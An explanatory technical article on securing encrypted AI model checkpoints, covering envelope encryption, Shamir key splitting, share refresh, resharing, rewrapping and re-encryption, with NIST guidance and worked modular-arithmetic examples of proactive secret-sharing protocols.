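# Key rotation, share refresh and re-encryption for large AI model checkpoints

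## Encrypted checkpoints, split keys and four things called rotation

Key rotation means replacing a cryptographic key, or the pieces it is split into, so that a theft or leak of the old key or pieces does less harm. In AI development, the data to protect is often a model checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), often with the state needed to resume training. Anyone who has the unencrypted weights can run the model without its developer's permission. A developer can therefore encrypt its checkpoints, so that it has to closely guard only a 32-byte key instead of terabytes of data. It can also split the key among several custodians (people or machines) so that none of them can use it alone.

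This arrangement has to hold for years, while custodians leave, intruders get into one machine and later another, and backups pile up in places nobody has listed. Administrators respond by "rotating" something, but the word covers four operations that change different objects and defeat different attacks. The hard part is that a new key doesn't affect existing copies of the old key or of the data encrypted under it, so how much any key change helps depends on who still has those copies.

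### What a checkpoint contains

Training a large model occupies thousands of GPUs for months, and some of them fail. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training in which 419 of 466 interruptions were unexpected failures of GPUs or machines. Training software therefore saves the state of the run at intervals, and after a crash the job restarts from the last save. The saved state includes the weights, the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch of data) and some small items. *FastPersist* (2024), a paper on faster saving, lists the position in the training data and the learning-rate schedule among these small items.

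Most large models are trained in mixed precision, where the GPUs compute with 16-bit weights (2 bytes each) and the optimizer keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy (4 bytes each). Adam, the usual optimizer, also keeps two 4-byte running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. A full training checkpoint therefore takes 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter. The running example will be a model with one trillion parameters, which has 2 TB of weights and a full training checkpoint of 14 TB.

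*FastPersist* gives the same factor of 14, and *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for smaller checkpoints, puts a full checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model. The other 12 TB are used to resume training. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), training cannot restart without the optimizer state, and *LLMTailor* warns that resuming without it can cause large spikes or noisy updates. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 2 TB.

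Public models of this size exist. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* family (2025) has one trillion parameters, and the company's newer open model, *Kimi K3*, has 2.8 trillion. Not every developer uses the conventional two bytes per weight, though. According to NVIDIA's page for the model, Kimi K3 uses a four-bit format called MXFP4. If all its weights were in that format, they would take up roughly 1.5 TB, compared with 5.6 TB at two bytes each.

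A checkpoint is also rarely one file in one place. Each GPU process writes its own slice, or shard (unrelated to a share of a key), and the system that Han and colleagues built keeps recent state in a machine's own memory, in a neighbouring machine's memory and in remote storage. The copies in memory are lost when the machines lose power. The remote copies, which can last for years, are the ones storage encryption has to cover.

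### From custodians to ciphertext

The standard way to encrypt something this large is envelope encryption, which uses two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the checkpoint. A second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key. Saving a checkpoint then goes as follows:

1. The saving machine generates a fresh random data key and encrypts the checkpoint with it.
2. It obtains a wrapped copy of the data key, that is, the data key encrypted under the wrapping key.
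3. It stores the wrapped data key beside the ciphertext and erases the plain data key from its memory.

To read the checkpoint, the custodians use their shares to apply the wrapping key, which decrypts the data key, which in turn decrypts the ciphertext. In the running example, any three of the five custodians are enough. The developer can therefore still open its model if two custodians lose their shares, and two dishonest custodians can learn nothing about the wrapping key by pooling their shares.

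The layers also limit the damage from a stolen key. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), the draft sixth revision of a general guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises using each data key to encrypt no more than, for example, a single file or disk sector, and each wrapping key to protect only a limited number of other keys. A stolen data key then opens only one checkpoint.

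Splitting a key does not protect the model during use, when some machine holds the plain data key and, soon afterwards, some machine holds the plain weights. Custodians can keep the wrapping key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that performs operations with a key without releasing it, or they can use protocols in which each custodian computes part of the unwrapping and nobody assembles the key, but neither measure protects the machine that loads the model.

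### Splitting a key

Adi Shamir published the usual method of splitting in 1979. It rests on the fact that two points fix a straight line and one point does not. Suppose that the secret is 7 and that any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The dealer, whoever does the splitting, picks a random slope, say 5, and works modulo 31, keeping only the remainder after division by 31. The line is

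f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 31),

and the custodians receive its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. The secret is the value at 0. Custodians 1 and 2 see that the line climbs by 5 in one step, so one step back from 12 it stood at 7. Custodians 1 and 3 see a climb of 10 in two steps and reach the same answer, as do custodians 2 and 3.

Custodian 1's share reveals only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. If the secret were 20, a slope of 23 would fit, since 20 + 23 = 43, which is 12 modulo 31. Every other candidate secret from 0 to 30 also has exactly one slope that fits, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the share rules out none of them. This is stronger than the security of a cipher, because no amount of computing power would help custodian 1 find the secret from this share alone.

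For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, f(x) = s + ax + bx², with random coefficients a and b. For a 256-bit wrapping key, the modulus is a prime slightly larger than 2²⁵⁶, so each share is about as long as the 32-byte key. Share renewal is possible because many different curves pass through the same secret at x = 0, so a key can have an entirely new set of shares without changing.

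### The four operations

Share refresh uses that freedom. The custodians replace all their shares with points on a new curve through the same secret and erase the old ones. Herzberg and colleagues published a protocol for this in 1995. The time between two refreshes is an epoch, and shares from different epochs cannot be combined to recover the key. Resharing gives shares of the same key to a different group of custodians, perhaps with a different threshold. Neither operation changes the wrapping key or anything beneath it.

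Rewrapping replaces the wrapping key by decrypting the data key with the old wrapping key and encrypting it again under the new one. The encrypted checkpoint stays in place. Amazon S3 has offered an operation of this kind since 2026. Re-encryption replaces the data key. With ordinary encryption, doing this in full requires decrypting every byte of the checkpoint and encrypting it again.

| Operation | What changes | What stays | What has to be rewritten in the running example |
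|---|---|---|---|
| Share refresh | All the shares | Custodians, wrapping key, data key, ciphertext | Five shares, about 160 bytes |
| Resharing | The custodians and their shares, possibly the threshold | Wrapping key, data key, ciphertext | One share for each member of the new group |
| Rewrapping | The wrapping key with its shares, and the wrapped data key | Data key, ciphertext | Five shares, and under 100 bytes for each checkpoint |
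| Re-encryption | Data key, wrapped data key, ciphertext | The weights, and the wrapping key if the developer wishes | 2 TB or 14 TB |

For the weights alone, the last row is more than ten orders of magnitude larger than the others, which is why people would like one of the smaller operations to be enough.

The official term "key change" is narrower than the common use of "rotation". Barker and Barker define it as replacing a key with another that performs the same function, which excludes share refresh and resharing. Their draft includes renewed shares only in footnotes on key destruction, as a remedy for keys "burned in" to memory that has held them for a long time. They also distinguish re-keying, in which the new key is independent of the old, from key update, in which the new key is derived from the old, and they forbid key update in US federal applications. The reason also applies to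 checkpoints. If a developer derived this year's data key from last year's by a known method, anyone who stole last year's key could compute this year's.

### Why keys change, and how often

Organisations change keys for four main reasons, and the reasons call for different operations.

One purpose of rotation is to limit the time of exposure. NIST calls a key's authorised lifetime its cryptoperiod. Barker and Barker explain that the choice of one year over two mainly reflects the greater chance that somebody gains unauthorised access to the key within two years, rather than the risk of codebreaking. A long interval also gives an intruder who needs three shares more time to collect them, and share refresh shortens that interval.

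Another reason is to limit the amount of data encrypted under one key, which only requires using new data keys for new checkpoints and leaving old checkpoints as they are. The third is staff turnover. When a custodian resigns, the developer wants that person's share to stop counting. Barker and Barker list the departure of a key's owner among the administrative grounds for revoking a key, but when five people each hold a share, resharing can remove one of them without changing the key.

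The last reason, recovery from a compromise, is the most demanding. Under the draft's rules, the organisation must stop encrypting with a compromised key and revoke it, though it may still decrypt old data under controlled conditions. Barker and Barker warn that an outsider with the key may be able to read everything encrypted with it, past or future. They add that the worst compromise is one that nobody detects. This is an argument for changing keys on a schedule as well as after an alarm, since scheduled changes do not depend on detecting a compromise.

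Changing keys more often is not always safer. Barker and Barker warn that where people distribute keys by hand, frequent changes may raise the risk of exposure, and a few well-run changes can be better than many careless ones. A ceremony that brings five custodians together with their shares is one example of this risk. They also accept longer cryptoperiods for stored data than for communications, because re-encrypting everything under a new key may be burdensome. They call the cost of key changes "painfully high" in some cases, such as very large databases. A 14 TB checkpoint presents the same problem, and a training run may produce hundreds of them.

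NIST's guidance on how long to use a key is in transition, but the edition in force is Revision 5 of its *Recommendation for Key Management*, from May 2020. It suggests using a symmetric data key or wrapping key to protect new material for at most two years, and to decrypt or unwrap existing material for at most three years after that. On this schedule, a developer who put a data key into service in January 2026 would stop encrypting with it by January 2028 and stop decrypting with it by January 2031. To keep the checkpoint longer, the developer would have to re-encrypt it under a new key before then.

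The December 2025 draft no longer sets fixed time limits for keys that protect stored material. For data at rest, Barker and Barker measure the encrypting period by the amount of data encrypted under the key, and let the decrypting period run for as long as the data must stay available or confidential. For keys that wrap other keys in storage, they measure the wrapping period by the number of keys wrapped, and the unwrapping period lasts until nobody needs the wrapped keys. The draft keeps the two-year figure for data in transit and for wrapping keys in automated key establishment. Barker and Barker add that a very long decrypting period may require re-encrypting the data under a different key or a stronger algorithm. They describe all the suggested periods as "only rough order-of-magnitude guidelines".

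The draft seems to suit archived checkpoints better, because a cap on how much one key protects reduces the loss whenever the theft happens. A five-year deadline does little against someone who copied the ciphertext in the first year. But Revision 6 is still a draft. Barker and Barker took comments until February 5, 2026, and in September *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*, a vendor guide from Encryption Consulting, still described it as unfinished and Revision 5 as the edition to follow.

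### How much one key can encrypt

The cipher also imposes hard limits. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007; NIST Special Publication 800-38D) specifies AES-GCM, the usual choice for bulk data. AES itself encrypts blocks of 16 bytes. GCM extends it to long messages by encrypting a counter that increases by one with each block and combining the output with the data. It also produces an authentication tag, a short check value that nobody can feasibly forge without the key. Each message encrypted under the same key needs a different initialization vector (IV), normally of 96 bits.

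The counter has 32 bits, and two of its values are unavailable for data, so the longest message GCM can encrypt is 2³² − 2 blocks of 16 bytes, or 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. The 2 TB of weights in the running example therefore need at least 30 separately encrypted segments, and the full 14 TB checkpoint needs at least 204. Each segment has its own IV and its own tag. Since a tag authenticates only its own segment, an attacker with write access could swap two segments or restore an old one undetected. To prevent this, the developer can put the checkpoint's identifier and the segment's number in GCM's additional data field, which is authenticated but not encrypted.

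The other limit is on the number of messages. If two messages share a key and an IV, an eavesdropper can combine the two ciphertexts to cancel out the encryption, and can also forge tags. A counter would prevent repeats, but Gueron observes in an Internet draft proposing a variant of GCM that keeping one is burdensome or error-prone in many systems, so they choose IVs at random. For random IVs, Dworkin's standard allows at most 2³² messages under one key. At that limit, the chance that any two of the 96-bit IVs match is about 2⁻³³, or one in nine billion.

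With segments of maximum size, this limit is very unlikely to force a key change for checkpoints, since 204 segments per save would allow about 21 million saves. But smaller segments are more convenient because a reader can fetch and verify them one at a time. With 1 MiB segments, a 14 TB checkpoint uses 13.4 million IVs, so a single data key reaches the limit after 321 saves, which takes less than two weeks at one save an hour. Using a fresh data key for every checkpoint removes the problem.

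NIST is revising the 2007 standard. In 2024 it decided to drop authentication tags shorter than 96 bits and clarify the rules for IVs. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025), issued in January 2025, concerned two approaches to raising GCM's usage bounds, according to Dworkin's *Planned revision of NIST SP 800-38D* (2025). The *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which closed on July 31, proposes a wider variant, wGCM, with 32-byte blocks, a 64-bit counter and perhaps 2⁶⁴ messages per key. With a counter that long, a developer could encrypt a whole checkpoint as one message, but might still prefer segments to allow partial reads. No draft text was available when NIST issued the second call, and the 2007 limits remain in force.

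### What an attacker may hold

Whether any of the four operations helps after a breach depends on what the intruder took.

Fewer than three shares reveal nothing about the wrapping key. But a mobile adversary, an attacker who compromises different custodians at different times and keeps their shares, may collect one share this year and two more over the next three years. If the custodians have not refreshed their shares in the meantime, the attacker can reconstruct the wrapping key from those three.

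Someone with the wrapping key still needs the wrapped data key and the matching ciphertext to decrypt a checkpoint. These two are usually stored together, so an intruder who copies one probably gets both.

A data key decrypts every checkpoint the developer encrypted with it, whether one or many. An attacker who has the data key no longer needs the custodians or the wrapping key, so rewrapping is useless against them. Re-encryption helps only if the attacker doesn't yet have the ciphertext.

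An attacker who steals a copy of the ciphertext cannot read it without the keys, but the developer cannot take the copy back. Re-encryption changes only the developer's copy, and the stolen one stays encrypted under the old data key. If the attacker also took the wrapped data key, the old wrapping key can still be used to decrypt the checkpoint after it is retired, and so can any three old shares from the same epoch. Cryptographic erasure, which makes data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key, works against this attacker only if no copy of the key survives.

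Against someone who holds the plaintext weights, no operation on keys or shares does anything for that checkpoint.

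## Herzberg and colleagues' 1995 protocol for renewing key shares

Share refresh defends against the mobile adversary, who collects shares from one custodian after another. Ostrovsky and Yung introduced this attacker in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991). The attacker moves through a network like a virus, infecting machines at the same rate as the defenders find and clean them. Only a fraction of the machines is infected at any moment, but over time the attacker may reach all of them.

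A rough calculation shows how much monthly renewal can reduce the risk. Suppose that each of the five custodians in the running example has a 1% chance of being compromised in any month, independently of the others, and that the intruder is always gone by the end of the month. Without renewal, the chance that three or more custodians are compromised at some point over five years is about 41%. If the custodians replace their shares every month and the old ones become useless, the attacker has to compromise three custodians in the same month, and the chance of that happening during the five years is about 0.06%. Much of this reduction depends on the compromises being independent. If all five custodians run the same software, one flaw could expose three of them in the same week.

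In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues published an efficient protocol for replacing the shares in this way. Ostrovsky and Yung's earlier method was designed to run arbitrary computations under attack and relied on a very large majority of honest machines. Herzberg and colleagues simplified that method's update step and applied the simpler version to a single shared secret.

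### Adding shares of zero

The custodians need to move from one random curve to another without changing the value at x = 0, and without any of them learning that value. They do this by adding random curves that are themselves zero at x = 0. A refresh has four steps:

1. Each custodian picks a random polynomial of the same degree as the one behind the current shares, but with a constant term of zero. For a threshold of two this is a line such as 3x, and for a threshold of three it is a parabola ax + bx².
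2. The custodian works out the polynomial's value at every other custodian's position and sends each value privately to its recipient.
3. Each custodian adds the values it received, and its own value for itself, to its old share.
4. Each custodian erases everything except the new share.

In the toy example, the secret is 7, the shares are 12, 17 and 22, and all arithmetic is modulo 31. Suppose the three custodians choose 3x, 11x and 20x.

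| | Custodian 1 | Custodian 2 | Custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from custodian 1 (3x) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Value from custodian 2 (11x) | 11 | 22 | 2 |
| Value from custodian 3 (20x) | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Sum | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Old share | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| New share | 15 | 23 | 0 |

The three lines add up to 34x, which is 3x modulo 31, so the new shares lie on 7 + 8x. Custodians 1 and 2 now hold 15 and 23. These differ by 8, and subtracting 8 from 15 gives 7, the same secret as before.

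Now suppose that an attacker stole custodian 1's share before the refresh and custodian 2's share after it. The line through the old share, 12, and the new share, 23, has a slope of 11 and gives 1 at x = 0, which is not the secret. The attacker cannot correct the error or learn anything about the secret, because every candidate from 0 to 30 has an original slope and a refresh that would produce the same two shares. If the secret were 20, for instance, an original slope of 23 and a refresh of 25x would produce them.

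Every custodian contributes to the change, so that no single custodian chooses the total. If custodian 1 chose it alone, an intruder on its machine would know how much every share changed and could update a share stolen from another custodian. Joint contributions don't prevent this in the toy example, because a single value fixes a line through zero. Custodian 2 sees its own share rise by 6 and can conclude that the total is 3x. With the running example's threshold of three, the total is a parabola with two unknown coefficients, and one custodian doesn't see enough to work them out.

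Alon, Galil and Yung (1995), in *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing “Verifiable Secret Sharing” Against Mobile Adversary*, distinguish a refresh run by the custodians from one in which the original dealer keeps the secret and sends out new shares each period. The dealer-led version suits key escrow, where the owner holds the key anyway, but not a wrapping key that nobody is supposed to hold whole, because an attacker could steal it by compromising the dealer's machine alone.

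### What the custodians have to erase

The refresh has no effect on old shares that still exist. If custodians 1 and 2 each have a backup from before the refresh, the backups contain 12 and 17, which still give 7. In the running example, an attacker would need three old shares from the same epoch and could take them from backups years later.

Herzberg and colleagues have each custodian erase its old share and all the variables it used in the refresh, including the values the custodians exchanged. Otherwise, someone who learned that the lines added up to 3x could subtract 6 from custodian 2's new share to get its old share, 17, and then combine that with a stolen 12.

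The protocol has no step that proves to the other custodians that one of them has erased its old shares. A custodian can take part correctly for five years and still keep every share, perhaps because its administrators image the disk each night. An intruder who then breaks in once gets its shares for all sixty months. If three custodians keep their old shares, an attacker can break into them in three different years and still find three shares from the same epoch, which defeats the purpose of the refresh.

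### Checking the other custodians' numbers

A dishonest custodian could also use the refresh to destroy the key. Suppose custodian 1 deals 4 + 3x instead of 3x. The new shares would still lie on a line and look normal, but the line would give 11 at x = 0 instead of the key, 7. Once everyone had erased the old shares, nobody could recover the key, and a developer would lose every checkpoint whose data key was wrapped under it.

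To prevent this, Herzberg and colleagues use a method that Paul Feldman published in 1987. Each custodian publishes a commitment to its polynomial, which fixes the coefficients without directly revealing them. To commit to a coefficient, the custodian raises an agreed number g to the power of that coefficient and takes the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

With toy numbers, g can be 7 and the prime 311. The powers of 7 modulo 311 repeat every 31 steps, so exponents behave like the numbers modulo 31 in the example. Custodian 1, who deals 3x, publishes 7³ = 343, which is 32 modulo 311. Custodian 2 privately receives the value 6 and computes 7⁶, which is 91 modulo 311. It then squares the published 32, which also gives 91. The results match, so 6 is the correct value at x = 2 on the line that custodian 1 committed to.

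If custodian 1 had dealt 4 + 3x, custodian 2 would have received 10, and 7¹⁰ is 169, not the 91 that the check requires. The check allows no constant term, so a polynomial passes only if it is zero at x = 0. Anyone could recover the 3 from the 32 by trial with numbers this small, but no ordinary computer can feasibly do so when the prime is thousands of bits long.

When a check fails, the recipient accuses the sender, but the recipient may be lying. The custodians can settle the dispute because they send the private values encrypted over a broadcast channel that everyone can see. The accused custodian reveals the disputed value and the random numbers used to encrypt it. The others encrypt the value again, compare the result with the original broadcast, and test the value against the commitment. If the value passes both tests, they mark the accuser as faulty. Otherwise, they mark the accused.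 All honest custodians end up with the same list of faulty custodians, leave out the polynomials from anyone on it, and alert the administrators.

Feldman's method has a drawback for wrapping keys. The custodians' initial commitments include g raised to the power of the secret. This number is usually already public for a signing key, but a symmetric wrapping key has no public counterpart. Herzberg and colleagues point out that the number reveals some information about the secret, such as its last bit. A large quantum computer could compute the rest. They note that their protocol also works with Torben Pedersen's commitments, which hide the secret however much computing power the attacker has. These seem the better choice for a key that has to protect a model for years.

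### Rebuilding a lost or corrupted share

Custodians can lose shares through crashes as well as attacks, and an attacker who cannot learn the key may try to destroy it instead. In the running example, destroying three of the five shares is enough. If nobody restored the lost shares, the attacker could spread this over several years too.

Each custodian keeps a commitment to every custodian's current share and updates these commitments at every refresh. Before the next refresh, all custodians broadcast their lists of commitments, and the majority version counts as correct. A custodian needs a replacement share if its commitment to its own share differs from the majority version, or if it missed the last refresh and still has an old share.

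The other custodians disguise their shares before sending them to a custodian that has lost its own, because the undisguised shares would let it work out the key. Suppose that custodian 3 loses its new share, 0. Custodians 1 and 2 pick random lines that are zero at x = 3, say 4(x − 3) and 10(x − 3), and exchange values as in a refresh. The lines add up to 14(x − 3), which is 3 at x = 1 and 17 at x = 2. Custodian 1 adds 3 to its share of 15, and custodian 2 adds 17 to its share of 23. They send custodian 3 the results, 18 and 9.

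These two values lie on a line that falls by 9 at each step and reaches 0, the missing share, at x = 3. At x = 0 the line gives 27 rather than the key, which is 7, so custodian 3 recovers its share without learning the key. The full version adds commitments so that a hostile custodian can't make custodian 3 recover the wrong share.

### What the proof assumes

Herzberg and colleagues prove that an attacker who watches the protocol and breaks into a limited number of machines gains almost no advantage in computing anything about the secret. The proof depends on several conditions, some harder to satisfy than others.

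The protocol requires that, in every epoch, the attacker compromise fewer custodians than the threshold and fewer than half of all custodians. A three-of-five split therefore tolerates up to two compromised custodians. A custodian whom the attacker controls during a refresh counts as compromised in the epochs before and after it, because the attacker sees both the old share and the new one. In the toy example, an attacker on custodian 1's machine during the refresh would see 12 and 15, and could then get the key with one more share from either epoch.

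Someone must also remove the intruder. Herzberg and colleagues assume that rebooting a machine from a clean state does this, and that administrators reboot it as soon as they detect a problem. An undetected intruder who stays on a machine receives every new share its custodian receives. Shares stolen from other machines still expire, but that custodian counts as compromised in every epoch.

The channels between custodians must be private, because an eavesdropper who reads all the values in a refresh can add them to a stolen share to get the share for the next epoch. Encryption won't keep the channels private for long if the custodians never change the keys that protect their messages. In the 1995 protocol, every custodian therefore begins each update by choosing a new key pair and signing the new public key with its old private key.

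An intruder who stole the old private key could sign a false public key and broadcast it. But the real custodian also broadcasts a key, so everyone sees two conflicting messages and knows that something is wrong. The administrators then reboot the machine and install its new public key on the other machines. The administrators never handle a share, but the custodians have to trust them to install the correct programs and keys.

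The proof also assumes that all custodians share a clock, that every broadcast reaches everyone at once, and that honest custodians erase their old data. Five organisations running a scheduled refresh can probably come close to meeting the first two assumptions. Erasure is harder to guarantee because ordinary storage and backup systems are designed to prevent data loss.

Each refresh requires little communication. In the running example, it involves twenty encrypted values and ten commitments. If the prime has 3,072 bits, the commitments take just under 4 KB, compared with 2 TB for the weights. *Long Live The Honey Badger*, a later paper on proactive sharing by Yurek, Xiang and colleagues, gives the 1995 protocol's communication as O(n³), meaning that it grows with the cube of the number of custodians, n. Each custodian broadcasts a message whose length grows with n, and n custodians receive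 it. This growth hardly matters with five custodians but does with several hundred.

### When messages arrive late

Messages on an ordinary network can arrive arbitrarily late, so a custodian who hears nothing from another cannot tell whether that custodian's machine has crashed or is just slow. Waiting for everyone would let one crashed machine block the refresh, but if the custodians go ahead without a missing message, they may not all leave out the same one.

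Suppose in the toy example that custodian 3's value reaches custodian 2 but not custodian 1. Custodian 1 adds only 3 and 11, which takes its share from 12 to 26. Custodian 2 adds all three values and gets 23. Together these shares give 29 instead of 7. Although both custodians followed the steps, they have lost the key if they have already erased their old shares.

An asynchronous protocol, which works without any limit on message delays, must therefore make the custodians agree on one set of contributions and ensure that every honest custodian eventually receives its part of each contribution in it. It must do this even if the attacker controls the order of messages and some of the custodians.

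Yurek and colleagues credit Cachin and co-authors with the first asynchronous solution. Its custodians split their existing shares among each other, then run an agreement protocol to decide which splits to use. The scheme's complexity is O(n⁴). Zhou, Schneider and van Renesse developed an asynchronous protocol called APSS, a name also used by a different scheme from 2022. According to Yurek and colleagues, the protocol by Zhou and co-authors was the first that could also change the group's membership, but its complexity is exponential in the number of custodians.

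Yurek and colleagues' own protocol reduces the complexity to O(n³), even when some participants crash or behave maliciously. They also criticise synchronous protocols for handling temporary outages badly. If a custodian goes offline temporarily, the others must exclude it and rerun the protocol, and they can then tolerate fewer real faults.

For a small group, the number of faults a protocol tolerates matters more than the exponent. The 1995 protocol tolerates just under half of the custodians being malicious, or two of five, while Yurek and colleagues' protocol tolerates just under a third, or one of five. Yurek and colleagues partly make up for this by treating secrecy and reliability separately. Their bounds allow a three-of-five split in which the key stays secret even if one malicious custodian works with another who follows the rules but shares what it sees.

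A developer with five custodians may do better with the synchronous protocol, run at an agreed time, as long as each custodian keeps its old share until all the others have confirmed that the checks passed. The asynchronous protocols are more useful in large networks whose operators cannot wait for one another.

### When most custodians may be dishonest

A cautious developer might prefer a threshold of four out of five, so that three dishonest custodians could not use the key. Shamir's method allows this, but the 1995 refresh protocol does not, because it requires a majority of custodians to be honest. Three dishonest custodians could outvote the two honest ones on which commitments are correct, and the two honest ones would not have enough shares to recover the key.

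Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2016), in *Brief Announcement*, presented the first proactive scheme for a dishonest majority. Its strongest guarantee is against passive attackers, who read a custodian's data but don't make the custodian break the rules. If the scheme is set up to rebuild shares that honest custodians lose, it tolerates fewer corruptions. Another version handles active attackers but is not robust, meaning the refresh may fail if they interfere. The communication complexity is O(n⁴) for one secret, or O(n³) when many secrets are refreshed together. Dolev and colleagues call their work a feasibility result.

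Offline custodians also make it harder to refresh shares. A developer might keep some shares on devices that stay disconnected for months, so that they are harder to attack. Kondi, Magri and colleagues (2019), in *Refresh When You Wake Up*, studied this arrangement for cryptocurrency wallets, where only some of the devices take part in each transaction. In their protocol, the online devices refresh the shares and the others catch up later, even if most of the online devices are dishonest.

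A custodian can erase its old share too early or too late. If custodian 1 in the toy example erases 12 and keeps 15, while custodian 2 never completes the refresh and still has 17, their shares give 13. If custodian 2 does complete the refresh but keeps its old share as a precaution, an attacker can use that share later. In their slides *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, Kondi, Magri and colleagues formalise a requirement they call unanimous erasure. They built and tested a practical protocol for groups of any size in which two devices are enough to sign. The running example has a threshold of three, so the protocol would not fit it without changes.

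### Present use, and the case where refresh is useless

Designers still use the same basic step. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) describes a way for several parties to produce signatures under ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant signature standard that NIST published as FIPS 204. To refresh the signing key's shares, each party makes a random sharing of zero and sends one piece to each of the others, and everyone adds the pieces to their current shares. This is the simplest 1995 version, before Herzberg and colleagues added commitments. The refresh depends only on how the parties split the secret, so it works with signature schemes developed after 1995, and for wrapping keys as well as signing keys.

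*Key Refresh*, a page of software documentation, describes a similar method in which the participants rerun the procedure that created the key, with every contribution set to zero, and add the results to their old shares. Researchers are still looking for versions that need less interaction. Lambić (2026) does so for systems that refresh often or continuously, in *Efficient Non-Interactive Key Refresh with Multiple Independent Refreshers for Threshold Cryptography*.

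None of these versions helps once the key itself has leaked. The refresh leaves the secret unchanged by design, so an attacker who learned 7 before it still has the right key afterwards, whether they combined three shares from one epoch or copied the key from a machine that had assembled it. The custodians may not know about the leak. They can refresh their shares every month for years, with every check passing, while someone else uses the same wrapping key to open their checkpoints.

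## Replacing a custodian by resharing the key

When a custodian resigns, administrators usually disable the person's account and take back the laptop. Neither step revokes the share, a number of about 32 bytes that anyone can use by combining it with enough other shares. The custodian may have copied it to another device or printed it, and cannot prove that no copy remains.

If one of the five custodians in the running example leaves with a copy of their share, anyone who obtains it needs only two of the other four shares to reconstruct the key. If a second custodian does the same, someone with both copies needs only one more share. The developer also has less margin for loss. After the first departure it has four custodians left, so it can lose only one more and still reconstruct the key.

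The remaining four custodians could refresh their shares with Herzberg and colleagues' protocol, which would make the departing custodian's old share useless but leave the group one custodian short. Resharing makes the old share useless and also fills the vacancy. It gives new shares of the same key to a new group, such as the remaining four and a newcomer, without anyone reconstructing the key.

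### Splitting the shares again

Resharing works because the key is a weighted sum of the shares. On a line, f(0) = 2f(1) − f(2), because moving from x = 1 back to x = 0 subtracts the slope, f(2) − f(1), from f(1). The weights 2 and −1 depend only on which custodians take part, so they don't have to be secret. With a threshold of three, custodians 1, 2 and 3 would use the weights 3, −3 and 1.

Schultz (2007), in *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing*, credits Desmedt and Jajodia with the first proposal, in 1997, for changing the shareholders, their number and the threshold. Their idea was that each old shareholder splits its own share among the new ones. Sharma and Srivastava (2026), in *PIVOT*, use a recent version in a system whose servers jointly compute a keyed function on inputs they cannot see. The resharing depends only on how the servers split their key, so the same steps work for a wrapping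 key:

1. A quorum of old custodians, at least as many as the old threshold, agrees to take part. Each multiplies its share by its weight.
2. Each picks a fresh random polynomial whose constant term is the weighted share. The new threshold determines the degree: a line for two, a parabola for three.
3. Each privately sends every new custodian the polynomial's value at that custodian's position.
4. Each new custodian adds up the values it receives, and the sum is its share.
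5. Once the new group has confirmed its shares, the old custodians erase theirs, along with the polynomials.

In the toy example, the last refresh left custodians 1, 2 and 3 with the shares 15, 23 and 0. Custodian 3 now leaves, and the developer wants to replace the whole group with custodians 4, 5 and 6. Custodians 1 and 2 can reshare the key on their own, so custodian 3 doesn't have to cooperate or even know about it. Custodian 1's weighted share is 2 × 15 = 30, and custodian 2's is −23, which is 8 modulo 31. Custodian 1 picks the line 30 + 4x, and custodian 2 picks 8 + 9x.

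| | Custodian 4 | Custodian 5 | Custodian 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from custodian 1 (30 + 4x) | 15 | 19 | 23 |
| Value from custodian 2 (8 + 9x) | 13 | 22 | 0 |
| New share | 28 | 10 | 23 |

The two lines add up to 38 + 13x, which is 7 + 13x modulo 31. Custodians 4 and 5 hold the shares 28 and 10, so the slope between them is −18, or 13 modulo 31. Going back four steps from 28 to x = 0 gives 28 − 52 = −24, which is 7 modulo 31. The other two pairs of custodians also get 7.

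Custodian 3 still has the old share, 0. If custodian 3 bribes custodian 4 and combines the old share with custodian 4's new share, 28, the line through the two points gives 9 at x = 0. They learn nothing about the key because the shares don't match, as with shares from before and after a refresh.

The new group may have a different threshold, but a higher one applies only to the new shares. If the developer moves from three-of-five to four-of-seven, any three of the old shares can still recover the key. The developer also has to reshare while at least three of the five old custodians are reachable, because two can neither reshare the key nor use it.

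### Dishonest custodians in both groups

During a handoff, the attacker may have people in both the old and new groups. In the running example, up to two old and two new custodians could be dishonest, a total of four, which is more than the threshold.

Schultz warns that a naive transfer can reveal the secret in this situation. Suppose the old custodians in the toy example ran an ordinary refresh and handed the new shares, 15, 23 and 0, to three successors. A dishonest custodian 2 would know 23 because it computed that share, and a dishonest successor to custodian 3 would receive 0. Together they could recover the key, even though each group had only one dishonest member.

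Splitting the weighted shares avoids this, because an old custodian knows only its own polynomial and never sees a finished new share. Sharma and Srivastava prove that resharing reveals nothing more about the honest old shares if the attacker controls fewer old custodians than the old threshold and fewer new ones than the new threshold. At least one honest custodian then contributes random coefficients that the attacker doesn't know. Their proof covers only attackers who read custodians' data while the custodians still follow the protocol.

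Schultz instead treated each newcomer like a custodian who had lost a share. The old custodians add two random polynomials to the current one. One is zero at x = 0 and refreshes the sharing, while the other is zero at the newcomer's position and hides everything except the newcomer's share. Old and new custodians need different position numbers, because an old custodian who had a newcomer's number would learn that newcomer's share.

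*CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) temporarily raises the threshold instead. The protocol is designed for blockchains, where committee members can leave at any time. In a three-of-five split, the committee would switch to a sharing that takes five pieces to recover the key, so four dishonest participants could not recover it. The new members randomise that sharing and then switch back to a threshold of three.

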